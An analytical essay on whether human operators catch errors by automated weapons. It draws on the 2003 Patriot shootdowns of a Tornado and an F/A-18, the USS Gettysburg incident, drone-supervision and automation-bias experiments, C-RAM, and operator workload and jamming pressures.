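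### The Tornado and the missing transponder reply

Patriot has an advisory mode, called semi-automatic, and a veto mode, called automatic. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes both. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and, after the 2003 shootdowns, led the Army's effort to improve crew vigilance.

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq had just started its descent to a base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The crew challenged the aircraft electronically, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

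The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight groups of contributory factors. The computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the descending Tornado matched them. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the crew no warning. The battery had working equipment for one encrypted type of transponder code, but nobody had loaded the simpler codes that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor view of the wider airspace.

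The British summary uses "autonomous" to mean this isolation, not automatic firing. Its account suggests that the crew had to approve the launch. They "launched the missile", and if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting could hardly have helped if the battery was going to fire without them. Kahn and her colleagues also report that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, though they don't say which. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, describes the operating protocol in the war as "largely automatic", so some doubt about the mode remains.

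The crew had about a minute, much longer than the few seconds that Singer describes. They used some of it to challenge the aircraft, looking for contrary evidence rather than obeying the system blindly, and the aircraft's faulty transponder made the wrong classification look right. But the British board also found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and didn't teach them to recognise false alarms. A crew with that training had little reason to ask whether a silent object descending towards a friendly airfield might be a friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder.

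*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command officials blamed the transponder for the misidentification and found that the crew had followed the rules. These findings are compatible with the British ones, but they omit the choices about software and training that made a single broken transponder so dangerous.

### The F/A-18 and an order that meant "fire"

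After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so they couldn't fire until someone returned them to ready. That human decision applied to the launchers rather than to any particular target. Once the launchers were ready, the battery would fire at whatever its computer had classified as a threat.

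Then radar interference produced a false track, and a battery reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. To prepare for a possible engagement, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The first available launcher fired a new type of missile, which uses its own radar seeker to search for its target in the last part of the flight. While searching for the ballistic missile, it hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

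The Defense Science Board summary gives the impression that the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, and Singer says much the same. Hawley, in a more detailed account, says the system never classified the aircraft at all. If so, a crew that studied the supposed missile's speed and height more carefully would have been studying interference. The useful check was whether another radar detected anything there.

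This case comes nearest to a true veto, but it is a poor example of someone declining to use one, because the director didn't know he was ordering a launch. A Patriot operator can still abort a missile in flight, and an Army board thought there had been enough evidence to do so. It recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley calls that hindsight, since the crew were doing what their training and commanders had encouraged. His defence slightly supports Singer, because if the crew let the missile fly on because they believed the false track, then trust in the computer played a part after the launch, even if it doesn't explain the launch itself.

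### Did operators have ten seconds?

Cummings took her figure of ten seconds to veto from a 2003 briefing by the Army command responsible for the batteries, but she applies it to both shootdowns and misdates the war to 2004. The figure doesn't match the British finding of about a minute for the Tornado. Neither Hawley nor the Defense Science Board's summary gives a number of seconds for the F/A-18.

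Both figures could be right if they measure different things. A crew might have a minute from the first alert but only ten seconds after the computer has computed a firing solution. Ballistic missiles also leave less time than most other targets, so ten seconds may describe those engagements. Without the briefing's exact wording, it is safer to treat the ten-second figure as a claim about some Patriot engagements than as the time available in either accident.

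### How the Army came to trust automatic mode

When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be no friendly aircraft to confuse with the enemy. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace. Hawley's early research for the Army found the automatic mode too "brittle" for use against aircraft, his term for software that can't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases.

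Opinion changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley heard reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down, and the Army came home confident. It then reduced its crews' training and experience. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about over-reliance on automation, but it had no effect. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002 official guidance made automatic engagement the default. Hawley has argued one side of this dispute for decades, so his account of who ignored whom may be biased. But the British board and the Defense Science Board agree with his main point, that the Army had taught operators to trust the system.

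That trust looks less reasonable given that Patriot was less reliable at choosing what to fire on than at sorting tracks. In 2003 coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the sky Patriot units were watching, while Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot was defending. The Defense Science Board puts this at about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Hawley counts only 11 Patriot engagements in the war, and two of them hit friendly aircraft, so the system was wrong in nearly one engagement in five, even though those were the only two such shootdowns in 41,000 sorties. An operator who had watched the computer sort thousands of tracks correctly could easily expect it to be just as dependable at choosing what to fire on.

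Eleven launches are too few to give a stable error rate, and they leave out any recommendation that a crew rejected. Still, two errors in 11 launches would change the trade-off between approval and veto. At the 5 per cent error rate in the hypothetical air-defence example, requiring approval gave up 19 correct attacks for each wrong one it prevented. At two errors in 11, it gives up four or five. That might still be too many when the missiles that get through could carry chemical warheads, as coalition commanders feared.

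After the second shootdown the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission from outside the unit. There were no further Patriot launches or ballistic missile attacks in that war, so it is unknown whether permission would have arrived in time.

### Was the Navy better at keeping people in charge?

According to Kahn and colleagues, the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot have similar automatic functions, but the two services use them differently. On an Aegis ship, several trained sailors help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned them that transponder equipment might be faulty. Army training relied more on "rote drills", which reward a crew for completing the steps quickly rather than for asking whether the target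 makes sense.

The contrast is plausible, but it doesn't show that sceptical training prevents accidents. The manual appeared three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it can't establish what Rogers's crew had learned. Under its instructions, sailors who are short of time and don't receive the correct transponder reply "must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor could distrust the equipment, as the manual recommends, and still shoot down a Tornado with a broken transponder.

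Involving several people doesn't guarantee several independent judgments. On the Vincennes, one supervisor's misreading became a label on a shared screen, and people who saw it heard later reports as confirmation. Three other crew members supported the claim that the airliner was descending, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached that conclusion independently.

On 22 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, accidentally shot down a Navy F/A-18F returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman after an attack on Houthi forces in Yemen. The ship fired two missiles after mistaking the jet for an incoming missile, according to The Washington Times (2025). It also nearly hit a second jet, whose crew watched the missile fall into the water, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. No one was killed or seriously injured.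 The Houthis had fired drones and cruise missiles at the strike group that night, sooner than the crew expected.

Janes reports that the Navy released its findings on 4 December 2025. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a 152-page investigation that found a rapid series of missteps, preceded by rushed training and equipment failures. In a summary carried by SeaWaves, the Navy listed the causes as too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the strike group, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the ship, its term for speaking up firmly when a superior seems to be making a mistake. The officer on the Vincennes who called out "possible COMAIR" had tried something like it.

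Automation isn't among those three causes. The summary doesn't describe Aegis firing by itself or the crew following a wrong recommendation from it. Failed equipment may well have left the crew with poor information about what was in the air, but that isn't the same as deferring to a computer's judgment. Judging by the causes the Navy gave, the Gettysburg is a case of poor teamwork under attack and adds no support to Singer's argument.

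### How much of Singer's claim survives

The Tornado shootdown is the best evidence for Singer, but even there "unwilling" is the wrong word for the crew. It suggests they had doubts and kept quiet because they thought the computer knew better. The British board described a crew who had no particular reason for doubt and whose organisation had taught them not to look for one. The Army had decided to trust the machine before they operated it. If so, the problem may depend heavily on training and procedure, and Singer was too quick to treat it as a general fact about soldiers and computers.

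The Vincennes shootdown raises a different worry, that people can misuse a machine's authority to support their own mistakes. Admiral Less trusted reports from an Aegis ship that the ship's own Aegis data contradicted. Teaching that crew to be more suspicious of computers might have made things worse.

There is some evidence that the Patriot accidents weren't isolated. Hawley reports that similar errors kept occurring in later tests of Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they hadn't been trained for. He wrote this 14 years after the shootdowns, when the Army had already started teaching crews to question the system's classifications. But he doesn't say how many errors occurred or how often operators caught them, so we can't tell from his account whether crews usually defer or do so only in unfamiliar situations.

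## Do people stop a machine that is wrong?

Unlike accident inquiries, experiments can show how often operators stop a machine that is wrong, because the researchers know when it is wrong and can count how often people catch it. The results so far suggest that people do overrule machines but also accept a large share of wrong recommendations. They don't show whether operators catch more errors when the machine needs their approval or when it acts unless they veto it.

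### Approval and veto in drone simulations

In 2002 Ruff, Narayanan and Draper tested people who supervised up to four simulated drones. They compared management by consent, in which operators had to approve the computer's plans, with management by exception, in which operators could only reject the plans within a set time. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) reviewed this experiment and a second one from 2004 in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*. They reported that operators managing by consent scored higher, had a better picture of the situation and trusted the system more.

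An experiment at MIT seems to point the other way. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, gave 12 people four simulated attack drones each and 30 minutes to destroy 19 targets. Nine of the 12 were Air Force officers or in officer training, but none had operated a military drone. Each person worked with one of four kinds of computer support:

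- **Manual.** A table listed each drone's targets and deadlines.
- **Passive.** A coloured timeline showed the same information.
- **Active.** The timeline also highlighted busy periods, and the computer suggested delaying some attacks to spread out the work.
- **Super active.** The computer armed and fired the weapons itself, after giving the operator up to 30 seconds to veto. This is management by exception.

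Everyone did one session with seven changes of plan and another with 13. The exception group scored highest, left drones waiting for the least time and best understood what was happening at any moment, but they were no better at predicting what would happen next. Their lead in score was statistically significant only in the busier session and only over the active group. The active group had done badly because they kept trying to rearrange the whole schedule and lost track of their drones.

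But the exception group made more targeting errors than the passive and active groups, though the manual group made the most. Occasionally, a message with an alert sound told the operator that a target was no longer on the list, and Mitchell and colleagues counted an error whenever a drone destroyed that target anyway. (Their summary calls these targets "friendly", but they were targets that the orders had cancelled.) The researchers thought the exception group had become complacent and left the firing to the computer.

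That explanation is plausible, but it rests on very little data. Each group had only three people, there were only eight wrong targets in the whole experiment, and the differences between the groups were far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.878). The pace of work had a clearer effect, since seven of the eight errors came in the busier session.

A less prominent result bears more directly on Singer's claim. Mitchell and colleagues counted 13 occasions on which the exception group correctly cancelled an arming or firing action. The group had three people with nominally five cancelled targets each, or about 15 chances in all, so they apparently stopped the computer most of the time. They used the veto button for only five of the 13; otherwise they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. But a message had told them the attack was wrong, which made their task easier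 than that of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, who had to work that out for themselves.

The MIT experiment also contradicts Ruff and his colleagues less directly than it appears to, because none of its four arrangements had the computer propose a shot and wait for approval. In the active mode, the computer proposed only delays, and the operator did the arming and firing. The result mostly shows that overloaded people do better when a computer takes over routine work. Approval could still be the safer way to handle a doubtful target.

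Some participants also dealt with overload by ignoring one or more drones. One operator left a drone circling over a target for more than seven minutes while he managed two others successfully. The drone missed its remaining targets, but it attacked nothing it shouldn't have, because it was in a mode that required a command to fire. In the exception mode, a drone that reached its target on time would have fired while the operator was looking elsewhere.

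People who must approve a machine's plans can also miss its errors. Cummings and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Dunlap and colleagues in which a computer proposed plans for four, six or eight combat drones. Nothing could happen without the operator's consent, and the operator could accept a plan, reject it or submit another. The proposals were usually correct, and operators began accepting them automatically. With more automation, they destroyed more objects that weren't targets.

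Yet in an experiment for the US Air Force, people did check the machine's work. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) reports that participants planning routes for one or three drones took longer when automation was high, because they were verifying an aid they couldn't fully rely on. They had time to do this in a simulator, but a crew with a countdown running may not.

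Ruff and Calhoun also found that people did better when two linked tasks, assigning jobs to drones and then routing them, had similar levels of automation. When one task was highly automated and the other wasn't, participants seemed to lose track of what the computer was handling. The Patriot director made the same kind of mistake by ordering launchers to "ready" without realising that the batteries were in automatic mode.

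### Time pressure in missile planning

Some of the earliest evidence that people accept bad military advice came from Cummings's laboratory. In 2004 she found that people were still likely to approve a computer's recommendations when the system was unreliable. She and Stephanie Guerlain also studied a different limit, how many Tomahawk cruise missiles one person can redirect in flight. They found that an operator could control up to 12 if the missiles flew and navigated by themselves and the operator dealt only with the mission. But an operator who can control that many missiles may not have the capacity to question a recommendation for each one.

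In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues tested whether people rely on a computer more when they are short of time. They analysed data from 16 participants, mostly MIT students, who had five minutes to match missiles with missions. The computer could produce a complete plan on request. Its plans always obeyed the fixed rules, such as which warhead a mission needed, but usually weren't the best available, and the participants knew this.

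In one of the two sessions, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the priorities, leaving 90 seconds to replan. The odds of calling on the computer doubled (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42), but overall performance did not change measurably. The computer may have made up for the lost time, or the pressure may not have been severe enough to hurt performance.

This is often the sensible way to use such a tool. The best result under time pressure came from a participant who accepted the computer's plan as good enough, then improved it by reassigning two missiles. Time pressure made people rely on the computer more on average, but some participants said afterwards that they should have used it when the orders changed and had been under too much pressure to think of it. Because the computer's plans were never seriously wrong, the experiment can't show whether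 people in a hurry would have noticed a bad one.

### Reversing a decision to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) used an adviser that was no more accurate than chance. In their first experiment, 135 people played the operator of an armed drone. Each saw eight aerial images in succession, for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on every image marking it as enemy or civilian. One of the images then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian.

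After the participant answered, a humanoid robot gave its opinion. It agreed in half the trials and disagreed in the other half, regardless of who was right. The participant could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot described itself as fallible and stressed that the decision belonged to the human. Participants did not learn during the 12 trials whether any answer was correct.

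People reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed and almost never when it agreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent when the robot disagreed. They still relied partly on their own memory, dropping wrong answers more readily than right ones. If they had reversed at the same rate regardless of memory, accuracy would have fallen to about 46 per cent.

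These figures also allow a rough estimate of how often people caught the robot's mistakes. The estimate assumes that first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot then disagreed, which is likely because the robot behaved randomly. On that assumption, participants whose first answer was right kept it a little under half the time when the robot disagreed. Those whose first answer was wrong hardly ever corrected it when the robot agreed with them. Overall, people ended up with the right answer in about a third of the cases where the robot was wrong. The earlier air-defence example used an invented figure of a half for the share of errors an operator spotted.

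Deferring to the robot was partly reasonable. Participants rated their confidence in their first answers at 55 out of 100 on average, and they could not check those answers because the symbol they had to remember was gone. Someone who is unsure and believes the robot is good at the task should change their answer. The mistake was believing the robot was good at it without evidence. People who rated the robot as more intelligent deferred to it more, and those who gave in had been less sure to begin with. They were no more confident afterwards, so they had followed the robot without being convinced.

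In a second experiment, Holbrook and colleagues varied how human-like the robot seemed. This made a modest difference, but most people still reversed their decisions when the robot disagreed. Holbrook and colleagues compared robots only with other robots. People might give way just as often to a human colleague who contradicted them, in which case the result would show that people defer to a second opinion, but little about machines in particular.

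### Does experience with AI help?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) compared advice from an algorithm with advice from a human analyst in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, Sweden, China and Russia. Respondents identified a military target, received advice from one of the two sources, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People with a little experience relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

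If that pattern holds for soldiers, a short course on AI could make matters worse by moving them from suspicion to overconfidence. The experiment was repeated in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were of similar age and education.

The researchers had thought the result could go either way. Officers might defer more than civilians, because they expect to fight at speed, know their own limits under pressure and often lack the technical background to see an algorithm's weaknesses. But West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and about making high-stakes decisions, and cadets have a personal reason to learn when such tools fail. The results were closer to the second expectation. The cadets were less prone than the public to misjudge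 the algorithm, and their trust was better calibrated, meaning that their reliance on its advice came closer to what the advice deserved.

This is the best recent evidence that over-reliance isn't a fixed trait of military personnel, and it counts against Singer's claim in its general form. But it isn't clear that training made the difference. The cadets were all at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets also answered nearly two years or more after the public did, by which time AI chatbots had become familiar to almost everybody. Fewer than half the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin accept that they can't prove that training explains the result.

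### When people reject good advice

Operators also cancel correct attacks, which leaves the airfield in the invented air-defence example undefended. That example assumed that the operator never rejects a good recommendation. Researchers call the habit of rejecting good recommendations algorithm aversion, and it can persist even when people have evidence that the algorithm would do better than they would.

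People seem more likely to stop a machine that has made errors, and the kind of error matters. *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006), published in the journal *Human Factors*, reports two experiments in which participants flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored its systems with an automated aid that could raise false alarms or miss events. The paper builds on earlier findings that false alarms make people less willing to respond to the aid's alerts, whereas missed events make them less willing to relax when it is silent. The crew of a battery that keeps reporting missiles that don't exist will therefore probably hesitate over a real one, which is a reason not to treat every refusal to follow the machine as good judgment.

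Some people distrust an aid before it has made a mistake. In the strike-planning experiment, several participants refused to use the computer because they didn't know how its algorithm worked and thought they could do better by hand. Boussemart and colleagues observed that these perfectionists seemed to suffer most when the orders changed. An experienced Air Force officer who was used to planning flights with a computer was content with the aid's imperfect plans.

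People may be warier still of a machine's moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, some participants got advice from a robot and others from a human. Participants were often openly suspicious of the robot's advice. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. Another found the robot useful for intelligence but not for advice. Nobody in the robot group described following its advice blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as saving more lives.

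That is compatible with Holbrook's result, though it sounds like the opposite. Somebody might think a computer has no moral understanding and still trust it to recognise a truck. Written explanations are also weak evidence of why people made a decision, because those who followed advice can easily describe the conclusion as their own. Holbrook and colleagues measured what people did after the robot disagreed, which is harder to misreport.

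The Vincennes shootdown is a poor example of aversion, although Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin use it as one. Aversion means seeing the machine's answer and preferring one's own, but the officer who passed on the false reports of a descent never looked at the altitude on his console.

### Why people defer

There are three main explanations, and they lead to different expectations about what would change an operator's behaviour.

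One explanation is **limited attention**. Checking takes effort, so busy people use the machine's answer as a shortcut. If this is the full explanation, operators with more time and fewer tasks should catch more errors. The MIT drone experiment fits, because wrong targets were concentrated in the busier session. In that experiment, 63 to 72 per cent of the time drones spent waiting was also due to operators not noticing that a drone needed them. The strike-planning result fits too. Holbrook's result fits less well because participants had unlimited time to answer, although the extra time gave them nothing new to look at.

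Another explanation is **belief in the machine's superiority**: people would defer even with time to spare, because they think the machine knows better. The link between deference and the robot's perceived intelligence supports this. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* adds further support with three experiments on a classification task. Participants followed a biased AI even when it was noticeably wrong. They kept making its characteristic error after they no longer had its help, and carried the error over to ambiguous cases. If they had used the AI only as a shortcut, the error should have stopped when the help did. Instead, they seem to have learned the AI's mistake as though it were a fact about the task, which is worrying for any military that trains operators on the same system they will later have to supervise.

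A record of success can strengthen both habits. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more errors of automation bias with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An improvement in the machine can therefore weaken the human check on it. Whether more wrong attacks get through depends on how much the machine's error rate falls and how many more of its errors the operator misses. In the invented air-defence example, an operator who reaches every case and catches half the errors lets through 25 wrong attacks per 1,000 recommendations when the machine errs 5 per cent of the time. Suppose she trusts a better machine more and catches only a tenth of its errors. She would let through 36 wrong attacks if its error rate were 4 per cent, and nine if it were 1 per cent.

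The last explanation is **shared responsibility**. An operator may feel that a decision partly belongs to the machine and so examine it less closely. In the MIT experiment, people in the exception mode readily changed drones' routes but were slower to interfere with firing. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the operators saw routes as their own job and firing as the computer's. This is a guess about three people's motives, and the other two explanations have better experimental support.

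Still, this explanation suggests that operators may behave differently when vetoing than when approving. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, even when the outcomes are the same. An operator who approves a wrong attack has acted to cause it, whereas one who fails to veto it has only failed to act. If she vetoes a correct attack, she has acted to stop the defence of her base. If she expects to be blamed accordingly, she will be more reluctant to intervene in veto mode than to refuse in advisory mode. She would then catch fewer errors when vetoing, and the invented example, which assumed that she catches the same share in both modes, would make the veto look better than it is. None of these experiments tested that directly.

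### How far do students and simulations stand in for crews?

Most of the researchers acknowledge the gap between their experiments and real military decisions. Holbrook and colleagues wanted only to make the decision feel grave, not to reproduce how the military identifies targets. Boussemart and colleagues point out that trained Navy planners might behave differently from the students they tested. Mitchell and colleagues thought their results could change significantly with expert operators. The West Point cadets are closer to the people who would make these decisions, but they were answering a survey for a small amount of course credit, and took a median of 12 minutes.

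Real crews may not do better than students, even though they have more practice, have far more at stake and work in teams. Practice can also teach the wrong habit. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to trust the system, whereas Holbrook's robot told participants that it could be wrong. An Army crew in 2003 may have had more reason to defer than a volunteer in a laboratory.

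Experiments also include far more errors than is realistic. Holbrook's robot was wrong half the time, because studying rare mistakes takes a great many trials. A real system may be right for weeks, and the review by Lyell and Coiera suggests that this is when people stop checking it. But operators who find out after each engagement whether the system was right could learn to distrust a bad one, which Holbrook's participants had no chance to do.

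The aids in most of these experiments were also simple by current standards. Holbrook's robot used scripted remarks, such as "I don't agree", and gave no argument. A language model can give reasons for its recommendation, which might help an operator spot a mistake if they reveal a false assumption she can check. But Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin note that AI errors now tend to be plausible falsehoods rather than obvious failures, and a fluent argument for the wrong target could be harder to resist than a bare label on a screen.

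## Why do militaries let machines act first?

Much of the pressure on armies is to give operators less time or more machines to watch, even though doing the opposite could help them catch a machine's errors. In August 2025 Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, head of the Pentagon's joint missile defence command, said he wanted systems that identify a threat and then "auto-select the right interceptor", according to Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* (2025). "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to," he said.

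Whether militaries need to let machines act first depends on the weapon. When a missile is seconds away from a ship, the crew has little choice. But militaries also delegate for other reasons, such as a shortage of operators or the fear that an enemy will decide sooner, and those reasons could apply to almost any attack, including attacks on people.

### Speed

Singer pointed out that some fights leave a person too little time to react even when the enemy isn't working at computer speed. For a defensive weapon, the time left for a human decision is roughly:

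*human time = detection distance ÷ closing speed − tracking time − interceptor flight time*

Suppose, using invented figures, that a radar detects a missile 10 kilometres away and the battery needs 20 seconds to track it and fly an interceptor out to meet it.

| Closing speed | Time until impact | Time left for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 33 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 400 m/s | 25 seconds | 5 seconds |
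| 500 m/s | 20 seconds | None |
| 900 m/s | 11 seconds | None, and the interceptor is 9 seconds late |

If the operator needs ten seconds to decide, the battery can stop missiles flying at up to 333 metres per second with her and up to 500 without her. Removing her saves the base only when the missile's speed is between those two. At 900 metres per second, the battery would be too late even without her.

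Earlier warning can also give the operator enough time. A radar that detected the 900-metre-per-second missile at 30 kilometres would restore the operator's 13 seconds. Gainey himself thought that adding sensors, intelligence and people mattered more than using more AI.

How many seconds a person needs is less certain. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, puts the minimum at about three, with extra time helping up to about seven. It cites a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, and identifying an aircraft from a radar track may well take longer than understanding a road. The group also says the crew that shot down the British Tornado had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry found they had about a minute, so that accident is a poor example of a deadline too short for human judgment.

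### C-RAM

Singer's example of a weapon that has to react faster than a person can is C-RAM (Counter Rocket, Artillery, Mortar), which he says shoots down incoming fire "without human command". It combines a land version of the Navy's Phalanx gun with separate radars and a warning system. The U.S. Army field manual *FM 3-01.44* (2022) describes how it works. Radars pick up a round early in its flight and predict where it will land. If the round threatens the protected area, the gun's own radar tracks it, and the gun fires at 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute.

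The manual attributes "autonomous target detection and engagement" to the gun's radar, which supports Singer. But *C-RAM transforms defense tactics* (Kenney, 2012), an Army news article about soldiers training on the system, describes "a human operator certifying the target". The manual also states that a platoon leader can get authorisation to engage from the base commander, but it doesn't specify whether that covers one round or a whole shift. A commander could hardly rule on every mortar shell, so he probably gives standing permission, and an operator then confirms what she can in the seconds available. If so, "without human command" was too strong, though an operator who has to confirm targets that quickly can't deliberate much.

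A gun that shoots down mortar shells may not need a human veto over each shot. A mortar shell follows a ballistic curve, unlike an airliner, and carries no people. The danger to bystanders comes mainly from the gun's own ammunition. On ships, Phalanx fires dense tungsten penetrators. These could do massive harm to people nearby on land, so the Army uses shells that destroy themselves in the air, according to The War Zone's *Centurion’s Roaring Whips Of Exploding Shells Are Still Engaging Rockets*. Designers dealt with that risk before anyone switched the gun on, which an operator with half a second to object could not have done.

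*Countering capability intercepts 100th rocket, mortar in Iraq* (Rider, 2008) reports that C-RAM made its first interception in Iraq in March 2006 and its hundredth two years later. The programme's director told Rider that the system had automatically aborted other possible engagements because its shells might have endangered friendly aircraft. The computer thus stopped engagements that people usually expect a human to veto.

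By then C-RAM had also issued more than 1,500 local warnings of incoming fire, which gave soldiers seconds to take cover. A false warning does little harm, so automating warnings is an easy decision. A Pentagon assessment, *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, found the detection, warning and interception functions "very effective" at reducing casualties. It did not separate their effects, so some of the benefit may have come from the warnings rather than the gun.

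The argument for an automatic gun is stronger at sea, because sailors can't take cover from a missile that sinks their ship. According to RTX's *Last line of defense*, a Phalanx destroyed a Houthi cruise missile that was seconds from hitting the destroyer USS Gravely, which had more than 300 sailors aboard. RTX makes the gun and so has a reason to advertise the episode. Still, a crew in that position gains very little by waiting longer and could lose the ship.

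### One operator, many robots

The next pressure Singer describes is economic. A robot that needs its own full-time operator doesn't save any personnel, so armies want one person to supervise several. RUSI, a London defence think tank, argues that NATO countries can't assume they will have the people or training capacity to give every drone an operator. It expects operators to set objectives for a group of drones instead of flying each one.

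The hope of fighting with fewer people is much older than robots. Richard Gatling wrote that he built his hand-cranked gun so that one man could do the work of a hundred and armies could shrink. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a history of weapons automation, recounts this and adds that armies didn't shrink and that machine guns went on to kill millions in the First World War. If robots need fewer operators, an army might likewise field more robots rather than use fewer people.

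A formula from robotics gives an upper limit on how many robots one person can handle. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, write it as

*number of robots = NT/IT + 1*

where NT, or neglect time, is how long a robot can run alone before its performance drops too far, and IT, or interaction time, is how long the operator needs to put it right. If a robot can run alone for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the operator can look after three others while it runs, which makes four. If each robot needs 60 seconds of attention, the answer is 2.5, so in practice two.

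That is optimistic, because it assumes that a robot gets help as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time to IT. A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. With an average wait of 30 seconds, the operator who could handle four robots can again handle only two. In their simulation of four attack drones, including waiting time cut the predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent, mainly because operators didn't notice when a drone needed them. Under management by exception, where the drones acted unless the operator objected, it still cut capacity by 36 per cent. This arrangement relieved the operator of much routine work, but she could still lose track of which drone needed her.

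Suppose an army wants one person to control ten of these robots. It can let each robot run alone for 270 seconds instead of 90, so the operator intervenes less often. Or it can cut the attention she gives each one from 30 seconds to 10, so she looks less carefully.

But a military can save most of its operators' time by automating the driving and flying, and still leave the decision to fire to a person. In the Army plan that Singer cites, two people supervised ten ground robots that did more and more for themselves but still needed permission to shoot.

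Requests to fire tend to come together, when a unit meets the enemy. If four robots request permission to fire at once and each request takes 30 seconds to judge, the fourth robot in advisory mode waits a minute and a half before the operator starts on its request. In veto mode with a 60-second countdown, she judges two requests and the other two robots fire without her review. The formula can't show this because it uses averages, and the operator's workload in battle is far from average.

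#### Singer's figures on workload

Singer reports that controlling two drones instead of one reduces performance "by an average of 50%", but he gives no source and doesn't define performance. If he means that each drone does half as well, two drones achieve no more than one. That can't be true in general, since Cummings and Mitchell list simulations in which people controlled from one to 12 aircraft, depending on how automated the aircraft were. Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre tested 24 people at the US Air Force Academy with three and then five simulated drones, and reported a significant degradation at five.

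He also quotes a NATO study, again without naming it, which called the goal of one operator controlling several vehicles "at best, very ambitious". That judgment has better support. *HRI Literature Review* (2012), a Canadian defence review of 53 works, found that researchers still hadn't achieved this goal for military use. In *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, a summary of work by a seven-country NATO group, Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006) warned that automation may even increase an operator's workload, because she has to monitor the automation as well as the vehicle. Sandia National Laboratories' *One-Control Many* describes a control system for a team of three to six ground and air vehicles, but notes that most unmanned systems in use need crews of several people.

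Singer was right that people struggle to control many robots at once, even if his 50 per cent figure is too simple. That difficulty is a good reason to automate more of a robot's work, but it is a good reason to let it fire on its own only if somebody has already decided that the army must have more robots firing than its operators can watch.

### Jamming and the last stretch of an attack

If a robot can't fire without a remote operator's permission, the enemy can stop it from firing by jamming the radio. Singer calls this loop between robot and operator "the vulnerability to cut". Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes fully autonomous killing but regards lost communications as the strongest military argument for autonomy, because a weapon that can't act alone may stop working when it loses contact.

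Armies in Ukraine face this problem daily. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by watching video from its camera. The signal tends to fail near the end of the flight, as the drone drops low and gets closer to the enemy's jammers. One remedy is for the pilot to mark the target on the screen while the picture is still good. Software then follows the marked object and steers the drone into it, even if the signal fails.

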